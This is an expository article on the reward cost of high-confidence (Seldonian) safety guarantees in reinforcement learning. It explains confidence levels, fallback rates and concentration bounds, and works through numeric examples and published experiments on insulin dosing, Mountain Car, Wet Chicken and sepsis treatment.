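# The performance price of high-confidence safety guarantees in reinforcement learning

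## What a high-confidence safety guarantee promises and what it costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. An organisation that might use it usually already has a way of making these decisions, such as a rule that chooses which advertisement a website visitor sees, or a formula for the insulin that a person with diabetes injects before a meal. Reinforcement learning produces a possible replacement, and high-confidence methods use a statistical test to decide whether to adopt it. They approve the replacement only if the data support the claim that it is safe, or no worse than what it replaces, at a confidence level that the user picks beforehand. The test has to allow for the chance that the data make the replacement look better than it is. This allowance also makes the test reject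 some replacements that are safe and better, which is why the guarantee reduces performance.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each situation. An episode is one run of a policy, such as a day of insulin dosing or one visitor's series of page requests. The return is the total reward of an episode, and the cost is the harm counted in it, such as the time the patient spent with low blood sugar. Both vary between episodes even under the same policy, so the methods evaluate a policy by its expected return and expected cost, which are the averages over infinitely many episodes. These averages can only be estimated from data.

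The baseline policy is the one already in use, which the user accepts as safe. A candidate policy is a new one proposed for certification. The safety limit is the largest expected cost, or the smallest expected return, that the user accepts. Users often set it at the baseline's level, so "safe" then means "no worse than the baseline".

### The guarantee in two forms

No finite data set can prove that a candidate respects the limit. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account by the group behind much of this work, explains that the group's methods don't require certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all. So the user also picks an error probability, δ, which is the highest acceptable probability of releasing a policy that breaks the limit. A common choice is 0.05. The confidence level is 1 − δ, though some papers use that name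 for δ itself.

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ for its expected cost. For returns, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\text{the procedure releases a policy } \pi \text{ with } J(\pi) < J_{\min}\big) \le \delta,$$

and for costs it is

$$\Pr\big(\text{the procedure releases a policy } \pi \text{ with } C(\pi) > C_{\max}\big) \le \delta.$$

A minimum on $J(\pi)$ and a maximum on $C(\pi)$ differ only in sign. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) covers both with a function $g$ that is positive when a policy is unacceptable, either $g(\pi) = J_{\min} - J(\pi)$ or $g(\pi) = C(\pi) - C_{\max}$. The condition is $\Pr(g(a(D)) \le 0) \ge 1 - \delta$, where $a(D)$ is whatever the algorithm $a$ returns from the data set $D$.

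### Split, search, test

The usual way of meeting this condition has changed little in a decade. The procedure divides the data into two parts; Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, put a fifth of the episodes into a part for searching and the rest into a part for testing. An optimiser uses the smaller part to find a single candidate with a high predicted return, and it avoids policies that seem unlikely to survive the test. On the larger part, which the search never touched, the procedure estimates the candidate's expected cost and adds a margin of error. The sum is an upper confidence bound, a number that falls below the true expected cost in at most a fraction δ of data sets. (With returns, the procedure subtracts the margin and gets a lower bound.)

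The safety test checks whether this bound, not just the estimate, is on the safe side of the limit. If it is, the procedure releases the candidate; otherwise, it keeps the baseline. Keeping the baseline is called the fallback, which papers write as "No Solution Found", and the fallback rate is its probability over repeated draws of the data. The certified set is the set of policies that would pass the test with the data at hand.

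The split matters because a search that uses the test data will favour policies that perform well on them by chance. Thomas (2015) illustrates this in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with two unsafe policies tested on the same data. If each test has error probability δ and either policy can be released if it passes, the chance of a wrong release can reach 2δ, and a real search compares far more than two policies. When he used one data set for both search and testing in preliminary experiments, the error rates were much too high.

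Often the only data come from the baseline, because nobody wants to run an untested candidate on patients or customers. The procedure then multiplies each recorded return or cost by an importance weight, the ratio of the episode's probability under the candidate to its probability under the policy that produced it. In other settings, the user can run the candidate without causing harm. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train a language model as the candidate, have it answer prompts held out from training, and score the harmfulness of the answers.

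That second setting makes it easy to see how a safe policy fails. Suppose an answer costs 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, the limit on expected cost is 0.20, δ is 0.05, and 800 held-back prompts are available for the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1, gives the margin

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{1600}} \approx 0.043,$$

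where $m$ is the number of test cases. The candidate passes only if its estimated cost is at most 0.157, or 125 harmful answers out of 800. Now take a candidate with a true expected cost of 0.17. It is safe, with room to spare. On average it gives 136 harmful answers, and it stays at 125 or below in only about 16% of draws. In the other 84% the user keeps the baseline.

Dropping the margin would fix this but break the guarantee, because a policy with a true cost of 0.21, which is over the limit, would then pass about a quarter of the time. With the margin, it passes in roughly one draw in ten thousand. That is far below the 5% the user was willing to accept, which suggests that some of the margin is unnecessary.

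### What the probability refers to

Only the data set is random in this guarantee. If we drew many data sets from the same source and ran the whole procedure on each, at most a fraction δ of the runs would release a policy that breaks the limit. Any particular policy either respects the limit or doesn't, so δ is not the probability that a given released policy is unsafe.

Thomas reports that people often get this wrong, and offers the example of an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on the performance of a new policy. The answer comes back as 0.8. The researcher may call 0.8 a 95% confidence lower bound, but may not add that the policy will achieve at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. (A statement of that kind needs a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior belief about the policy.)

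A safety guarantee can hold even when every released policy is unsafe. Thomas describes a procedure that falls back with probability 1 − δ regardless of the data, and pairs it with a limit that no policy can meet. The guarantee still holds because the procedure releases a policy with probability only δ. In general, the share of released policies that are unsafe can be as high as δ divided by the probability of release. If δ is 0.05 and a procedure releases a policy for one dataset in ten, up to half of the released policies could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. Ordinary procedures should do much better than this, but anyone judging a certificate should ask for the fallback rate along with δ.

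The guarantee also concerns an average over episodes, so an insulin policy that respects a limit on expected cost will still produce some days with dangerously low blood sugar. A user who worries about a rare and serious event can set the cost to 1 if it happens and 0 if not, which makes the expected cost equal to the event's probability. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must miss malignant tumours at most 0.1% of the time. The 0.1% is a probability over patients for one fixed classifier, while δ is a probability over data sets.

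The guarantee assumes that future customers or patients will resemble those in the data. If they change, the stated error probability is only approximate, as Thomas and colleagues warned in the policy-improvement paper.

### From lower bounds to the Seldonian framework

This line of work started with *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), which showed how to use episodes from older policies to compute a lower confidence bound on the expected return of an untried policy. The motive was commercial, because a company will hesitate to try a new advertising policy based on an estimate that might be far off. The policy-improvement paper of the same year added a search for a candidate policy and the option of returning no policy.

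Thomas's dissertation renamed the method from "high confidence policy improvement" to "safe policy improvement" because the first name wrongly implied that the method would improve the policy with high confidence. An older method, conservative policy iteration, does guarantee improvement with high confidence when the current policy is far enough from optimal. On a small grid-navigation problem, however, Thomas found that it needed more episodes to justify a single policy change than his own methods needed to get close to the best policy. He adds that its inventors never meant it for practical use as a safe algorithm.

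These early methods guarded against only one kind of harm, a drop in return. The 2019 paper extended the scheme to other definitions of harm and other kinds of machine learning, and called it the Seldonian framework, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user specifies one or more measures of undesirable behaviour, $g_i$, and an error probability δ_i for each. The designer of the algorithm is responsible for ensuring that the conditions hold, without knowing how the data are distributed. The guarantee applies to each condition separately, so two conditions at δ = 0.05 are guaranteed to hold together only with a probability of at least 0.90, unless the user combines them into one. In the reinforcement learning version, the user can label harm in the record of an episode instead of writing a formula for it. An algorithm that meets the conditions only under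 approximations, such as treating averages as normally distributed, is called "quasi-Seldonian".

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a 2017 preprint of the framework, raises two objections to the obvious alternative, which is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Its example is a regression that predicts the aptitude of job applicants. First, the user has to choose the weight of the penalty, and a weight half as large as needed breaks the limit, while one twice as large makes the predictions needlessly poor. Second, no weight protects against a small data set, on which a discriminatory rule can look perfectly fair by chance. Setting a limit in units that the user understands, and testing against it, deals with both problems.

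Thomas and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the limit forbade any increase in low blood sugar over the initial dosing policy. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar often proposed policies that increased it. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it began to improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The researchers call this a proof of principle on simulated patients, but it gives a fair idea of how long a user must wait for an improvement in exchange for the guarantee.

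### The price in three parts

The guarantee first reduces reward, because only cautious policies pass the safety test. When increasing reward also increases harm, the best safe policy tends to be right at the harm limit, and a policy exactly at the limit passes the test with a probability of about δ at most. The search therefore has to aim for a policy well inside the limit, which earns less reward. The designer partly controls how far inside. One regression algorithm in the 2019 paper doubles the predicted margin during the search, because a candidate that only just seems good enough will often fail the test.

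Users can also miss out on improvement when a candidate fails the test, because they keep the baseline however good the candidate was. The size of this loss depends on how much room the baseline left for improvement. Falling back also requires a tolerable baseline, and Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be usable if some new decision has to be made even if the test fails.

These two losses add up in a simple way. Let $J^*$ be the expected return of the best safe policy, $J_0$ that of the baseline, $\bar{J}$ the average expected return of the policies that the procedure releases, and $F$ the fallback rate. The average shortfall is

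$$(1-F)\,(J^* - \bar{J}) + F\,(J^* - J_0).$$

If the baseline scores 0.50, the best safe policy scores 0.70, released policies average 0.64, and the fallback rate is 40%, the shortfall is 0.036 from releases and 0.080 from fallbacks. A designer who looked only at the quality of released policies would overlook more than two thirds of the shortfall. The guarantee doesn't cause all of the 0.036, because a search on limited data would miss the best policy even without a test. The fair comparison is with an ordinary learner that has the same data.

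The third part is the extra data that a certified procedure needs before it performs as well as that ordinary learner. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, so a user with the time or money to collect more episodes can recover some of the lost reward and avoid some of the fallbacks. The policy-improvement paper names this need for data as a main drawback of its method. In one of its experiments, the strictest test never changed the policy with 50 episodes. Importance weights increase the amount of data needed. *Bootstrapping with Models*, a 2016 paper on confidence intervals for untried policies, describes the data needs of the bounds then available as prohibitive in fields such as robotics, where each episode takes time on a physical machine. The split also increases the data needed, because episodes set aside for the test cannot be used to search for a better candidate.

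## How the confidence level and the number of episodes set the reward lost

The safety test adds a margin of error, $w$, to a candidate's estimated cost and compares the sum with $C_{\max}$. This is the same as comparing the estimate alone with a stricter limit, $C_{\max} - w$. A user with a limit of 0.08 and a margin of 0.03 therefore gets the best policy whose estimated cost is at most 0.05, and gives up any extra reward from policies with estimates between 0.05 and 0.08.

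### Margin times multiplier

Let $V(c)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most $c$. The reward lost to the margin is

$$V(C_{\max}) - V(C_{\max} - w) \approx \lambda w,$$

where $\lambda$ is the slope of $V$ at the limit, i.e. the reward gained per unit of extra cost allowed. This slope is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The name comes from a standard way of solving constrained problems, which drops the limit and charges every policy a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost, so that the optimiser maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda\,C(\pi)$. This price is the penalty weight that a user would have to guess in order to do without a limit. The right guess, which puts the policy exactly on the limit, equals the slope of $V$.

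The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how quickly reward falls as the safety margin $w$ grows. If a slightly more aggressive policy would earn much more reward for a little more harm, $\lambda$ is large and even a small margin loses a lot of reward. The margin loses no reward, and $\lambda$ is zero, when the highest-return policy already causes less harm than $C_{\max} - w$.

The rule is exact only when $V$ is a straight line. A user can always mix two policies by tossing a coin at the start of each episode, and the mix has the average of their returns and the average of their costs. So $V$ never curves upwards, and its slope can only get steeper as the limit tightens. As a result, $\lambda w$ tends to understate the loss when the margin is large, while $w$ times the slope at $C_{\max} - w$ overstates it, so the true loss lies between the two.

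Algorithms for constrained problems often compute $\lambda$ while finding the solution. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, solved small grid-navigation problems as linear programmes, in which the unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state. A linear-programming solver typically returns the multiplier of every constraint together with the solution. For larger problems, a user can train policies at several levels of strictness and read the slope off a plot of reward against safety. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which presents a training method for hard safety constraints, includes a plot of reward against the probability of staying safe. Policies trained with a "safety bias" parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 fall close to a straight line on it. The safety bias is a training parameter unrelated to δ, but the plot suggests that a constant $\lambda$ can be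 a fair approximation over a useful range.

The user can lose at most the improvement over the baseline, because they can always keep the baseline. Let $C_0$ be the baseline's expected cost. Once $w$ exceeds $C_{\max} - C_0$, a candidate can pass only if it is safer than the baseline. Where reward and harm rise together, no such candidate earns more reward than the baseline, so the user loses the whole improvement.

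The reward lost follows a different pattern when the limit is on the return itself and is set at the baseline's level. The policy with the highest return then also exceeds the limit by the most. If its advantage over the baseline is larger than the margin, the user gets the full advantage, and otherwise the user gets none of it. Thomas and colleagues set the limit this way in the policy-improvement paper and kept δ at 0.05 throughout. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strict test yielded no change with 50 episodes, an improvement with 900, and an optimal policy with 5,000.

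*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) presents a procedure for choosing N when a language model writes N answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The procedure picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over N = 1. The gap between the estimate and its lower bound varies with N, so the procedure can choose a smaller N than the one with the best estimate. This effect vanishes as the sample grows. The guarantee of doing no worse than N = 1 is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately with a finite sample.

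### A running example

In a simple example, a policy has one setting, $a$, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher values making the policy more aggressive. Its expected return is $0.50 + 0.30a$. A fraction $0.02 + 0.10a$ of its episodes contain a violation and have a cost of 1, and the rest have a cost of 0. The baseline is $a = 0$, with an expected return of 0.50 and violations in 2% of episodes, and the limit on expected cost is 0.08. Someone who knew these formulas would choose $a = 0.6$, which reaches the limit exactly and has an expected return of 0.68. The available improvement over the baseline is therefore 0.18, and the multiplier is $0.30/0.10 = 3$.

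The user doesn't know the formulas and has to test each setting. To isolate the effect of the margin, suppose that each setting has its own $n$ fresh test episodes, so the user needs no importance weights, and that every estimate equals the true value, so luck plays no part. The example also leaves out the correction for testing several settings. Real tests are rarely this simple, and each of these complications increases the reward lost.

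The margin is again Hoeffding's. It follows from setting $e^{-2nw^2}$, a bound on the chance that an estimate falls short of the true cost by $w$ or more, equal to δ:

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0387. The estimated cost must then be at most 0.0413, which allows $a = 0.213$ and a reward of 0.564. The loss compared with perfect knowledge is 0.116, or three times the margin, as the rule predicts. The same calculation for other values gives:

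| Error probability δ | Margin, n = 1,000 | Reward | Margin, n = 10,000 | Reward | Margin, n = 100,000 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.564 | 0.012 | 0.643 | 0.004 | 0.668 |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.015 | 0.634 | 0.005 | 0.666 |
| 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.504 | 0.019 | 0.624 | 0.006 | 0.662 |
| 0.000001 | 0.083 | 0.500 (fallback) | 0.026 | 0.601 | 0.008 | 0.655 |

With 1,000 episodes, a user who wants 95% confidence keeps about a third of the available improvement. At 99.9%, the user keeps almost none of it, since the largest value that passes the test is $a = 0.012$. At 99.9999%, the margin is wider than the 0.06 gap between the baseline's cost and the limit, so the user falls back to the baseline.

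### Confidence against data

The margin grows only with the square root of $\ln(1/\delta)$. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million cuts the permitted rate of wrong releases by a factor of 50,000 but makes the margin only 2.15 times wider. So a user who avoids fallback loses only slightly more reward going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence than they did getting to 95%. Each further tenfold cut in δ also reduces reward by less than the one before. With 10,000 episodes, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces reward by 0.013, lowering it to 0.001 takes away another 0.010, and lowering it to 0.0001 another 0.009.

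The reward lost by raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% depends on the number of episodes, $n$. With 100,000 episodes, the loss is 0.013, or 7% of the available improvement. With 10,000, it is 0.042, nearly a quarter of the improvement, which some users would consider large. With 1,000, the higher confidence level eliminates all the improvement that remained at 95%.

The reason is that the user is close to a threshold. Let $n_0$ be the number of episodes at which the margin equals the gap between the baseline's cost and the limit:

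$$n_0 = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,(C_{\max} - C_0)^2}.$$

With fewer episodes than this, the user keeps the baseline. With more, and with $V$ a straight line as in the example, the user keeps a share $1 - \sqrt{n_0/n}$ of the improvement. In the example, $n_0$ is 417 at δ = 0.05, 960 at δ = 0.001 and 1,919 at δ = 0.000001. This explains why 99.9% confidence is nearly worthless with 1,000 episodes: the user is only 40 episodes past the threshold. The formula also shows how slowly the rest of the improvement arrives. Keeping half of it takes $4n_0$ episodes and keeping nine tenths takes $100n_0$, which at δ = 0.05 means about 1,700 and 42,000. (These thresholds are specific to Hoeffding's inequality, and a tighter one would lower them.)

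With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, a user gets a reward of 0.564. Doubling δ to 0.10 raises the reward to 0.578, moving the limit from 0.08 to 0.09 raises it to 0.594, and doubling the number of episodes raises it to 0.598. Quadrupling the episodes would give 0.622, about what the user could get from the original 1,000 by lowering the confidence level to 50%. Relaxing δ is therefore a weak way to recover reward, unless it moves the user across the threshold.

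Other guarantees scale in much the same way. Solving Hoeffding's margin for the number of episodes gives $n = \ln(1/\delta)/(2w^2)$. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that improves a policy step by step and has to keep every intermediate policy safe. The number of episodes it requires before each step also grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$ and with a variance divided by the square of the tolerable error. If the current policy seems to exceed the limit, the tolerable error shrinks as the excess grows, and past a certain excess no number of episodes is enough.

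*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) guarantees that any shortfall from the baseline is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log(C/\delta)/N}$, where $C$ depends on the data and $N$ is a threshold that the user picks. Even with a fixed data set, a higher $N$ gives a firmer guarantee but a smaller improvement.

Some designers accept modest confidence when test episodes are scarce. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) describes a training method that replaces its policy only if an evaluation shows, with some minimum confidence, that the new policy is better. The evaluation episodes count towards a budget of one million interactions, so a stricter check leaves fewer interactions for learning. The paper reports good performance with ten evaluation episodes and a confidence parameter between 0.1 and 0.2. For comparison, Hoeffding's margin with ten episodes and δ = 0.1 is 0.34 on returns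 scaled from 0 to 1, and few improvements are that large.

### Rare harms

In the example, even the baseline causes harm in one episode out of fifty, but many harms that people want to certify against are much rarer. If all the violation rates in the example were ten times smaller, with a limit of 0.008 and a gap of 0.006, then $n_0$ at δ = 0.05 would rise from 417 to about 41,600, because $n_0$ is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Much of that increase comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for costs that vary far more than those of a rare yes-or-no event. A simpler argument shows how much of the increase is unavoidable.

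Suppose the test episodes contain no violation at all. A policy with violation rate $\varepsilon$ produces such a clean record with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If the user certifies every policy that has a clean record, this is also the chance of certifying a policy whose rate is just above $\varepsilon$. To keep it at or below δ, the user needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

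episodes. At δ = 0.05 this comes to roughly $3/\varepsilon$. The tumour classifier mentioned earlier, which may miss at most 0.1%, would need about 3,000 test cases without a single miss. The figure rises to 6,900 at 99.9% confidence and to 13,800 at 99.9999%. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million cases for a margin of 0.001, even at 95%.

Dividing δ by ten adds only $2.3/\varepsilon$ episodes, whereas certifying against a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many episodes. With fewer than the minimum number of episodes, no policy can be certified, however safe it is, and the user loses the whole improvement whatever the multiplier. This minimum also assumes that no failures occur during testing. With one miss among the test cases, the classifier would need about 4,740 cases at 95% confidence, and a classifier with half the permitted miss rate would get through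 3,000 cases without a miss only about 22% of the time.

*SMC-ES* (2026), on the automatic design of control policies, guarantees with confidence at least $1 - \delta$ that the policy has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of breaking a safety constraint or earning less than a stated minimum reward in a scenario. The same test therefore covers both safety and reward. Because the policy must almost never earn less than the minimum, a small $\varepsilon$ tends to result in a low guaranteed reward.

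### Experiments that vary the confidence level

Few published experiments vary δ and report the effect on reward. The clearest is in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022). It uses Wet Chicken, a simulated river on which a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline scores 29.5 and the best possible policy scores 43.1. For each method, the paper reports the average over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, which shows what an unlucky user would get.

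With one million recorded steps, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced the score from 32.1 to 31.9 for a method that uses Hoeffding's inequality, and from 35.4 to 34.9 for a version whose bound also uses the variance of the data. Both versions limit how far the new policy can move from the baseline, rather than accepting or rejecting it as a whole, and a wider error margin allows a smaller move. The margin has to hold for 125 combinations of state and action at once, so the logarithm in the bound is already large, and a tenfold cut in δ widens the margin by only about 10%. That should shrink the gain over the baseline by about 9%. The reported gains fell by close to that amount, from 2.6 to 2.4 and from 5.9 to 5.4.

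The method guarantees that the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than a chosen amount. Halving that amount from 8 points to 4 reduced the reward much more, lowering the scores to 30.9 and 33.2. Scholl and colleagues also note that the guarantees held in every run, which suggests that the margins were wider than necessary.

The comparison also includes DUIPI, which treats its estimates as normally distributed. Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.9% did not lower DUIPI's score with one million steps, but lowered it from 37.7 to 35.4 with 500,000. With fewer steps, DUIPI at 99.9% only returned the baseline without its random actions, whereas at 99% it still achieved a slight improvement with 100,000 steps. DUIPI shows the same pattern as the method in the running example, although the two work quite differently.

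Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, varied δ from 0.1 to 0.00001 for search rankings learned from simulated clicks, with between 100 and a billion recorded interactions. The margin is a training penalty for moving away from the ranking policy that collected the clicks, rather than a pass-or-fail test. Lower values of δ kept the trained policy closer to that baseline, with little difference between 0.0001 and 0.00001, and Gupta saw no downside to the lowest value. This is surprising because the margin comes from Cantelli's inequality and grows with $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$, so it widens about 105 times over this range, while a margin from Hoeffding's inequality would widen 2.2 times.

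Two things probably explain the result. First, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of interactions, so a billion interactions can offset a factor of 105. Second, learning without caution worked poorly when there were few interactions. On one data set with 400 interactions, an ordinary learner scored 0.389 on a measure of ranking quality, while the baseline scored 0.435. The penalised learner scored 0.434, far above the ordinary learner but well below the 0.479 of a ranker trained on the true relevance labels.

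Satija and colleagues ran a pass-or-fail test at five values of δ, from 0.1 to 0.9. They used hospital records of 20,954 patients to look for better treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To pass, a new policy had to do at least as well as the clinicians on both survival and avoiding treatments that the clinicians rarely used. They tested a learned policy and several mixtures of it with the clinicians' policy.

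When the learned policy aimed at both goals equally, the estimated survival return was 86.4 at every value of δ. When it aimed at survival alone, the return was 65.95 for every δ from 0.1 to 0.7, which is the clinicians' own score on those patients. At δ = 0.9 it rose to about 91, but only with one of the two estimators tried in the test, and the released policy then relied on rare treatments more than the clinicians did. These are estimates from recorded data, apparently from a single split of the patients, and Satija and colleagues warn that they don't show the policies are ready for use. Comparing only δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.7 for the survival-only policy could wrongly suggest that extra confidence doesn't lower the return, because the test had rejected every candidate at both settings.

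## Choosing the inequality behind the certificate

The running example has used Hoeffding's inequality, but other inequalities give a smaller margin from the same 1,000 episodes at the same δ. The best of them for this example raises the reward from 0.563 to 0.635, while doubling the number of episodes under Hoeffding raises it only to 0.598. The inequalities require different assumptions about the costs and use different amounts of the data.

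### Bounds with a guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent costs within a known range. The margin used so far, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, is for costs between 0 and 1, and for a range of width $r$ it is $r$ times as large. The margin doesn't depend on the observed costs, so a user can calculate it before running any test episodes. But it has to be wide enough for the most variable costs possible, which are at each end of the range half the time. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the inequality to test runs of policies, warns that it can be conservative when the outcomes cluster well away from the ends of the range. It is also conservative when nearly all the outcomes are at the same end, as in the running example, where a violation rate of 8% gives a standard deviation of 0.27, about half the worst case of 0.5.

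Bennett's inequality uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of the costs. For costs between 0 and 1 its margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n},$$

which for large $n$ is about $2\sigma$ times Hoeffding's. But nobody knows the true variance, and *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that putting the sample variance in its place doesn't always give a valid bound. A sample that happens to contain too few violations has too low an average and too low a variance, so the margin is smallest when the user most needs it.

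The usual remedy comes from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. They proved that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation $s$ by more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(n-1)}$ with probability at most δ. They then spent half of δ on this claim and the other half on Bennett's inequality. If $\hat{C}$ is the average cost in the test episodes, the result is the empirical Bernstein bound:

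$$\hat{C} + \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Halving δ puts the 2 inside the logarithms, and the allowance for an underestimated variance raises the constant in the last term from 1/3 to 7/3. The last term shrinks as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it hardly matters in large samples but dominates in small ones. At δ = 0.05 and with 51 episodes or fewer, it is larger than Hoeffding's entire margin, so the bound is looser than Hoeffding's even if all the observed costs are identical. *STaR-Bets* (2025) attributes the looseness of such bounds on small samples to the preference for a simple formula.

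Yes-or-no costs need no inequality at all. The number of violations in $n$ independent episodes follows a binomial distribution, so a user can calculate exactly how likely any count is at any violation rate. After $k$ violations, the upper bound is the rate $U$ at which $k$ or fewer violations would have a probability of exactly δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. With $k = 0$ it reduces to $(1-U)^n = \delta$, the rule for clean records in the previous section. It requires every cost to be 0 or 1, so it no longer applies once the user multiplies the costs by importance weights.

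Anderson's 1969 bound uses the whole distribution of the sample. It takes the curve that shows the share of episodes at or below each cost level and puts a band around it, wide enough to contain the true curve with probability 1 − δ. The bound is the highest average cost of any distribution that fits in the band. This amounts to moving a fraction of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the episodes from the lowest observed costs to the highest possible cost. If even the lowest observed costs are well above zero, the move adds less than Hoeffding's margin. With yes-or-no costs, it turns zeros into ones and adds practically the same margin as Hoeffding's bound, so it doesn't help in the running example.

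Anderson's inequality gives a much more useful lower bound when returns have a long upper tail, because it depends on the largest observed return rather than the largest possible one. Thomas and colleagues compared the bounds on 100,000 importance-weighted returns from Mountain Car in their paper on off-policy evaluation. The returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but in principle a single return could exceed a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 and empirical Bernstein gave −129,703. Neither is informative, since these returns cannot be negative. Anderson's bound was 0.055. A version of empirical Bernstein that caps large values, explained in the next section, reached 0.154. However, Anderson's bound requires all the episodes to come from the same policy, whereas Hoeffding's and empirical Bernstein only require the returns to be independent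 and have the same expected value.

### Unused risk in the running example

The table shows how many violations each bound allows in 1,000 episodes when the limit is 0.08 and δ is 0.05. As before, it assumes that the observed rate equals the true rate. The reward under Hoeffding's bound is 0.001 lower than in the previous section because the number of violations must be a whole number.

| Bound | Violations allowed | Setting $a$ | Reward | Chance that a policy just over the limit passes |
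|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 41 (4.1%) | 0.21 | 0.563 | 1 in 2 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 52 (5.2%) | 0.32 | 0.596 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Exact binomial | 65 (6.5%) | 0.45 | 0.635 | 4.2% |

The user keeps 35% of the available improvement with Hoeffding's inequality, 53% with empirical Bernstein and 75% with the exact bound. The user would need about 6,700 episodes to get the exact bound's margin of 0.015 with Hoeffding's inequality.

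The last column explains the difference. The user accepted a 5% chance of releasing a policy that breaks the limit, but Hoeffding's inequality uses almost none of it. This keeps the error rate far below δ, which the user didn't ask for, and lowers the reward. With the exact bound, the chance is 4.2%, and it can't get closer to 5% because allowing 66 violations instead of 65 would exceed the limit. To allow 65 violations under Hoeffding's inequality, the user would have to state a confidence level of 36%, although the true confidence is over 95%.

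Unused risk also makes fallbacks more common. A policy with a true violation rate of 5%, well within the limit, passes in about 11% of random draws of test episodes under Hoeffding's inequality, 65% under empirical Bernstein and more than 98% under the exact bound.

A low rate of wrong releases doesn't always mean the bound is loose. In the policy-improvement experiments of Thomas and colleagues, the tests of released policies were wrong less than 0.6% of the time on Mountain Car and never on the other two problems, even with approximate bounds. The search looks for candidates clearly better than the baseline, so few of the candidates tested are close enough to the limit for a wrong release to be likely.

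### Approximate bounds on skewed data

Student's t and the bootstrap are designed to use exactly the allowed risk, but they rely on an assumption that is not quite true. The t-test treats the sample average as normally distributed and sets the margin at $t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is about 1.65 for a large sample and δ = 0.05. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed one, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to set the bound, without assuming a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues used 2,000 such samples and a variant called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew.

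Thomas and colleagues compared the t-test and the bootstrap with their own guaranteed bound, the capped version of empirical Bernstein, in a simulation. They drew data from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail like that of importance-weighted returns. For sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, they computed 95% lower bounds on the mean in 100,000 trials and counted how often each bound was above the true mean, an error that a 95% bound may make in up to 5% of trials. The guaranteed bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% throughout.

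The apparent safety of the approximate bounds in these results depends on the direction of the test. When data have a long upper tail, a sample with an unusually high average usually contains several very large values. These values also increase the standard deviation, which widens the margin and keeps the lower bound down. A limit on cost needs an upper bound, which the same skew can make too low. A sample that misses the rare large costs has a low average and a low standard deviation, so the t-test adds a small margin to an estimate that is already too low.

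Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) tested this case in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*. They computed 95% upper bounds for 10,000 samples of each size. In small samples, the t-test's error rate exceeded 5% both for a distribution with a long upper tail and for a uniform distribution, which has no skew.

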